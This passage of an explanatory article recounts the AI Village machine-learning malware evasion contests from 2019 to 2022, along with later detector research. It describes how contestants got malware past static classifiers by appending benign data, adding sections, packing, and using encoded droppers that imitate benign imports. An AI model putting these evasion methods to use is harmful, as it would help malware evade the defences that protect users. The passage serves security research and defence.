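|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | Not stated | Over 50% | Over 50% | Under 0.5% |
| Debski | Installed programs | Over 70% | Over 70% | Under 5% |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Windows programs | 71.2% | 87.7% | 0% |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Windows code libraries | 56.4% | 80.6% | 0% |

The figures for the neural networks agree well enough, since all are above one half. Debski's limit for EMBER is ten times Endgame's. The two limits are compatible, but Debski thought the rate he saw was too high for real security software, so it was probably well above zero. Files that come with Windows are an easy test, and a detector that classifies them correctly can still misclassify less common programs.

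The Brazilian team also ran the models on malware from a public collection. Of the uncompressed files, MalConv detected 65% and the non-negative version 55%. Both networks flagged clean Windows programs more often than they flagged this malware. The malware sample was small, at about 150 files, but the detectors could hardly tell malware from clean programs. Their low thresholds should, if anything, have made evasion harder, because an altered file had to look more benign than most clean programs.

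### Scores, faults and resets

About 70 people registered, and 11 of them got at least one file past at least one model. MRG Effitas does not say how many of the others tried. William Fleshman, the lead author of the paper on non-negative networks, reached 150 points at 15:25 UTC on 28 August. Another contestant reached the same score a few hours later. Anderson and Balazs checked Fleshman's files over the following days and declared him the winner. The contest formally closed on 24 October.

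The scoring system had problems for most of the three weeks before Fleshman won. Balazs came home from Las Vegas to complaints from contestants and made about sixty changes to the code. He admitted that the system had rejected valid files and accepted invalid ones, and that some people had wrongly believed for days that they had a perfect score.

By his own account, Debski earned 3 points for his first submission because only one file passed the behaviour check. He assumed that his changes had broken the malware and spent an evening building a test machine to find out why. His next submissions got stuck in processing. The organizers then fixed some of the faults, and his score rose to 141 without further work, but by then others had 150 and the contest seemed to be over. On 26 August the organizers admitted another fault and reopened the contest, and about a dozen of his files no longer counted.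 He quickly climbed back to 150, at almost the same time as other contestants. The next morning there was another reset, and he had no time left to continue. ESET reported his provisional score as 133.

Debski believed he would probably have won if he had not wasted time on faults he had not caused. This is plausible, as he had led by a wide margin for several days and Balazs confirmed the kinds of fault he described. The order of the top finishers depended partly on when the server was working and who was free that week, so it is a poor measure of skill. The finding that several people defeated all three models is much more reliable.

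The Brazilian team came second. It reported on its research blog that it was the second to get past every model (SECRET, 2020), so it was very probably the contestant who finished a few hours after Fleshman. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021), a later set of slides, lists the result as a draw for first place. The team did tie on points, but it finished later. It had its own sandbox and submitted only files it had already tested, which probably spared it some of the trouble Debski had.

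The team's method appears to conflict with the rules as Debski describes them, which banned droppers and self-extractors, programs that unpack their own contents when they run. The team wrote a dropper, a new and ordinary-looking program that carries the original malware inside it, writes it to disk and starts it. They then added data from benign software. Debski gave up a similar idea of his own for fear of disqualification. He explained that there is no good way to catch such programs with static detection, because legitimate installers work the same way and flagging them all would raise too many false alarms.

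Debski may have understood the ban more broadly than the organizers did. He explained "droppers" as "downloaders", which fetch their malware from the internet. The Brazilian team had written downloaders but did not submit them, because the sandbox had no network connection. Endgame did not ban either type of program in its announcement or press release. Ceschin and Botacin also say that the 2021 contest introduced a ban on writing the malware to disk. Still, a dropper that carries its own malware is hard to distinguish from a self-extractor, and by Debski's interpretation the second-placed entry should not have counted.

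### Three ways past the models

Balazs sorted the successful changes into appended data, added sections and packing. None of these requires gradients, so white-box access seems to have helped contestants mainly by letting them check scores on their own machines.

Appending data to the end of a program usually leaves its behaviour unchanged because Windows ignores the extra material, but MalConv does not. Debski compared the network to an image classifier that has to tell wolves from sheep, and that will probably label a picture of a wolf "sheep" if someone enlarges the picture and fills the new space with sheep. The Brazilian team found that large amounts of random data were enough to mislead ordinary MalConv, and that enough text from benign programs misled all three models. EMBER was vulnerable because some of its features are totals or averages over the whole file, which added text can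 shift without removing any malicious strings. Oliveira and colleagues suggested that detectors should rely on whether a feature is present rather than how often it occurs.

A PE file is divided into sections, such as those for code and data, and some contestants added whole sections from known benign programs. The added sections contain benign patterns that MalConv can detect, and they change the file structure that EMBER analyses. Adding sections is riskier than appending data, and it broke some of the samples. Changes to the file header had mixed results. Debski found one header entry that strongly biased EMBER towards a benign verdict, but the Brazilian team got only six samples through by replacing other header values with those of a benign program.

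Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it when it runs. A static model can then examine only the routine and what looks like noise. Packing alone often made malware easier to detect, because the models had learned to associate packing with malware. When the Brazilian team applied a popular packer to unpacked malware, EMBER's detection rate rose from 67% to 88%. The team got better results with a less common packer and appended data, but some of the samples then failed to run. Commercial detectors have a similar bias. When Balazs packed the Windows calculator with several products, machine-learning engines flagged the result as malicious.

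In all three classes, the contestants changed features that happened to accompany malware or benign software in the training data, without changing the harmful behaviour. At a conference a year later, the organizers said a general solution for all three models was "not that hard" to find, according to the abstract of Hacktivity's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020).

### Layered defence and commercial products

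Balazs concluded that defenders should combine machine learning with signatures (known patterns from earlier malware), behaviour monitoring and other rules. His examples show why the combination helps. Appending data rarely defeats a signature scanner, because the original bytes are still there. Packing is the most common way to evade signatures, but many antivirus engines can unpack files, and behaviour monitoring can still observe what a packed program does when it runs. He added that attackers can also evade a layered defence with more effort, and that more layers will probably raise more false alarms. Endgame and ESET also recommended layers. Both companies sold layered products, so they had a commercial interest in this advice. The contest's design supports it, however, because the sandbox recognized the behaviour of files that all three models had classified as benign.

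The scores do not measure how often the same files would get past a commercial product. Endgame called its models "naked" because they lacked the lists of known good and bad files that a product would use. It had also trained them on comparatively little data. The neural networks raised more false alarms than customers would tolerate, and vendors do not normally give attackers their model's parameters.

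There is some evidence that the methods also work against commercial antivirus engines. Balazs found that adding sections to a file helped it evade at least one commercial machine-learning engine. The Brazilian team uploaded its files to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines, and found that fewer engines detected the altered versions. For one sample, the number fell by almost half. The team attributed this to machine learning inside the engines, but Balazs suspected that some engines use shortcuts, such as counting a file's sections before checking signatures. Older detection methods are not necessarily more robust. Fleshman and colleagues compared two machine-learning detectors with four commercial antivirus products and found that the machine-learning models could be more robust to modified malware, though perhaps slower to adapt to truly new attacks.

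## Later contests and research, 2020 to 2026

### The 2020 contest

The evasion contest returned in June 2020 with new sponsors, Microsoft and the network-security company CUJO AI. Anderson, who now worked at Microsoft, again organized it with Balazs. In its announcement, Microsoft (2020) described it as building on the contest launched at the AI Village a year earlier.

The new rules addressed several weaknesses of the 2019 contest. In 2019, two of the three models had flagged more than half of benign files. Contestants could now submit their own detectors, which had to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of benign files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and answer within five seconds. Attackers had only black-box access, which returned just a verdict of malicious or benign. Because several people had reached the top score in 2019, ties went to whoever used the fewest queries.

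Attackers knew more about the detectors than Microsoft had announced. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), everyone had the EMBER model, which the organizers supplied as a baseline. Only two teams submitted valid detectors, and one of them, the Brazilian team that had come second in 2019, also entered as an attacker, so it faced just one unfamiliar model. The limit on false positives, 1% on the organizers' hidden files, did not guarantee a low rate on other files. SECRET, the Brazilian team's research group, complained that the models still flagged most files from the Windows system folder.

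About 60 people registered, and five got at least one working file past a model. In the last hours Ryan Reeves overtook the Brazilians by using fewer queries, and the organizers declared him the winner. Balazs then found that he had introduced a bug while fixing a smaller one. Because of it, the system had accepted every file as working for the final five days, even if the file crashed. The corrected ranking put the Brazilian team first with all 150 points, and the runner-up had fewer than 50.

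### The winning defence

A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig won the defenders' track with a system called PEberus. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's principle as diversification. A file counts as malware if any one component flags it, so an attacker has to get past all of them.

| Component | What it does | Attack it is meant to stop |
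|---|---|---|
| Checks on unused space | Flags filled gaps between sections, too much data after the last section, and duplicate sections | Added benign content |
| Four tree models based on EMBER | All ignore most header fields; three also ignore data beyond the program's size in memory | Altered headers, appended data |
| Monotonic model | Counts byte patterns; a higher count can only raise the malware score | Added benign content |
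| Signatures | Match well-known malware families | Known malware |
| Record of earlier files | Flags a file that closely resembles one already judged malicious | Repeated small changes |

The monotonic model applies the idea behind non-negative MalConv to decision trees. It uses the absolute count of each pattern, because an attacker can lower a relative frequency by adding other material. Here Quiring and colleagues cited the Brazilian team's paper on the 2019 contest, so this part of the design draws on that year's results. Monotonic models usually detect less malware, so Quiring's team used this one only as an additional defence.

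Of the attack files that still worked, 23% got past PEberus, compared with 58% for the Brazilian team's detector and 94% for the EMBER baseline. PEberus stopped every file in which an attacker had added benign content chosen by a genetic algorithm. Signing the malware with a home-made certificate worked for 18% of files. The Brazilian team got all 50 samples through by encoding the malware inside a dropper, whose contents a static detector cannot easily reconstruct. Quiring and colleagues suggested adding an analysis of the running program, which they had left out because of the five-second limit.

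The ranking of the defences is fairly convincing because the gaps are large, but the percentages depend on who attacked, and there were only five attackers. The results also don't show how much each component contributed.

### The Brazilian attack and detection by similarity

The Brazilian team began with its methods from 2019. According to *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020), appending random bytes and text from benign programs earned 44 points: 36 against EMBER, eight against the team's own detector and none against PEberus. The old dropper then defeated EMBER completely, but not the other two detectors.

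They imitated the Windows calculator to fool their own detector, which classified the calculator as benign with full confidence. The detector relied on the list of system functions a program imports, so they added the calculator's imports to the dropper in code that never runs. For PEberus, they disguised the malware inside the dropper, either by combining each byte with a fixed key (XOR) or by rewriting the file as plain text characters (Base64). The 2019 dropper's code already had a place for such a step.

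This took 741 queries, or about 15 for each of the 50 samples. Each sample could earn three points, and the average of under five queries that Ceschin and colleagues give per sample is actually per point. They argued that an intrusion detection system might not notice five attempts. Fifteen is still very few, but would be somewhat easier to notice.

The disguise also reduced detection by commercial products. Balazs uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of the antivirus engines detected them, compared with 62% for the winning team's versions. When he packed the originals into self-extracting archives with WinRAR, an ordinary compression program, the average fell to 53%. Ten files are a small sample, and VirusTotal does not reproduce everything an installed product does, but elaborate methods were evidently not needed to reduce detection.

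Training on earlier attacks did not solve the problem. Ceschin and colleagues retrained their detector with 594 altered files from the 2019 contest. It then caught all of their 2020 files, up from none, but it also flagged 78.54% of clean Windows programs, up from 0.1%. A detector that flags so many clean programs will catch most malware even if it has not learned to tell the two apart.

A side effect that the team had noticed in 2019 led to a more promising countermeasure. Samples disguised in the same way resemble one another because their droppers share the same headers, instructions and libraries. According to SECRET, the team presented this effect at a conference that year and later added a similarity check to its own sandbox. In 2020 it compared files with ssdeep, a program that scores how much content two files have in common. More disguised files than originals registered as similar,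 but very high scores became rarer because the dropper's own bytes diluted the content that two samples shared.

Ceschin and colleagues proposed that a security product could use one detected dropper to find the rest. An attacker would then have to evade every model every time, since a single failure could expose the whole batch. They did not test this as a defence. PEberus already compared new files with those it had flagged, and all 50 droppers still got past it. But it compared only byte statistics, which change when the malware is encoded. Comparing the droppers' shared code might work better, though it would also have to avoid flagging legitimate installers.

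### New targets in 2021 and 2022

The third edition ran from August to September 2021. Microsoft sponsored it and CUJO AI hosted it. The contest added a track in which contestants altered phishing pages to fool a detector without changing how the pages looked. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that web pages are easier to modify than programs, so more people could take part. Registrations doubled to more than 120, and four contestants got perfect scores in the phishing track.

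In 2021, for the first time, nobody reached the maximum score on malware. The Brazilian team won both malware tracks, with 196 evasions out of a possible 300 against six detectors submitted by contestants. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the winners used one query for every two evasions, but its own totals of 600 queries and 196 evasions work out to about three queries per evasion.

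The organizers also reported that the best detectors were evaded less than 0.2% of the time across almost 90,000 submissions in 2021. Comparing this rate with PEberus's 23% in 2020 cannot show whether detectors improved, because the 2020 figure covers only working files that had already fooled at least one detector, whereas the 2021 figure includes failed attempts. One contestant alone made 55,701 queries, according to the score table published by Ceschin and Botacin.

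In 2022 the organizers dropped malware from the contest. Anderson, Balazs and Eugene Neelou ran it, with a launch session scheduled for the Friday (AI Village, 2022). The phishing track became harder because some models now examined the page as a browser would build it, which defeated the previous year's trick of encoding the page's code.

A new track covered facial recognition, the subject of Harang and Rudd's 2019 tutorial. Contestants had to alter pictures of ten celebrities so that a model would identify each celebrity as each of the other nine. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) had said that only faces that still looked like the original would earn points. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the final scoring counted only the model's confidence. The scores therefore show how far contestants could mislead a model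 by editing pictures directly, but give little evidence about disguises that a person would overlook. The organizers wrote that the malware tracks might return, but no later edition is known.

### Static malware classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Joyce, Zak and colleagues, including Anderson, published a much larger successor to the contests' baseline in *EMBER2024* (2025), with data on more than 3.2 million files in six formats, such as Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. They trained a decision-tree classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks, where it caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test left out files on which antivirus products gave no clear verdict, so the classifier would probably perform worse on everything a company receives.

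The team also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first. A new detector would be most useful against this kind of malware, though the files were not necessarily altered to fool machine learning. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test but 0.572 on these files, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well it finds malware without raising false alarms. Such scores fall when malware is rare in the test, as it was here. That cannot explain most of the drop, because the classifier scored 0.899 on a test with even less malware, all from families missing from the training data.

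*EXE-Bench*, by Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison of how well detectors resist deliberate evasion. They trained 30 static detectors on the same files from 2017 or earlier and attacked them with up to 500 queries per sample. The attacks overwrote unused header bytes, inserted data before the first section or added sections from benign programs. The robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and summarizes how much malware a detector still catches as the changes grow from a few bytes to several megabytes. It is not a detection rate. Each of the other two columns combines missed malware and false alarms in a single score, also from 0 to 1.

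| Detector | Files from the training period | Files from 2019 to 2022 | Robustness to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a network reading the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

MalConv and the EMBER trees perform equally well on ordinary files from the training period. Under attack, MalConv does much worse, which is consistent with the Brazilian team's 2019 observation that it was easier to mislead. BBDnn's good result may be partly accidental, because much of the added content lies beyond the part of the file it reads. Several detectors with mathematical guarantees against small changes did worse than the plain versions, because attackers made much larger changes.

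The trees' score of 0.80 is still a poor guide to how safe they are, because *EXE-Bench* used only unpacked malware and did not test droppers or encryption, the methods that beat every model in 2020. Another comparison, *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), covers part of this gap. Detectors trained without a collection of heavily obfuscated files did substantially worse when tested on that collection. Adding it to the training data made them less accurate on SOREL-20M, a large dataset that Harang and Rudd had published in 2020. The Brazilian team had found a similar tradeoff in its retraining experiment.

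Balazs and others had recommended layered detection after the first contest. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built from signatures, an EMBER-type classifier and a model that analyses a program's behaviour in an emulator. The first two take a fraction of a second but the last often takes several seconds, so the system sends a file to the last stage only if the classifier's score is inconclusive.

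This shortcut lets attackers bypass the behavioural model if they can get the classifier to label a file benign with high confidence. Ponte and colleagues tested attackers with four levels of knowledge, and those who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively. For the least informed attackers, the researchers used the EMBER model from the 2019 contest's code repository as a stand-in for the target. Layered detection remains the best available defence against droppers, but a system that skips the behavioural model loses some of that protection.

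### The village's own contests

The village included the evasion contest in its programme each year from 2020 to 2022, but its other contests moved away from malware. In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who had been on the 2019 deepfake panel, announced a bounty for finding ethical flaws in an algorithm. The village's schedule lists it as the "Twitter Ethics Bug Bounty" and includes a session for the winners on the Sunday.

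The capture-the-flag game grew most. In 2022 it ran for a month on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. NVIDIA, which helped host the game, reports more than 3,000 participants from over 70 countries in *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*. The 22 challenges included poisoning training data and working out whether a particular record had been used to train a model. One challenge remained unsolved until the organizers gave hints. The 2019 game had been open only during the village's hours, so much of the growth probably came from letting people play from home. The 2023 game had 27 challenges and 1,345 participants, according to Repossi's *Kaggle DEFCON31* (2023).

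From 2023 the village also held public tests of language models, in which visitors tried to make chatbots give false or harmful answers. The 2026 edition included a game in which players tried to spot deepfakes. Unlike the audience for the Tom Perez video in 2019, the players knew that some of what they saw was fake.
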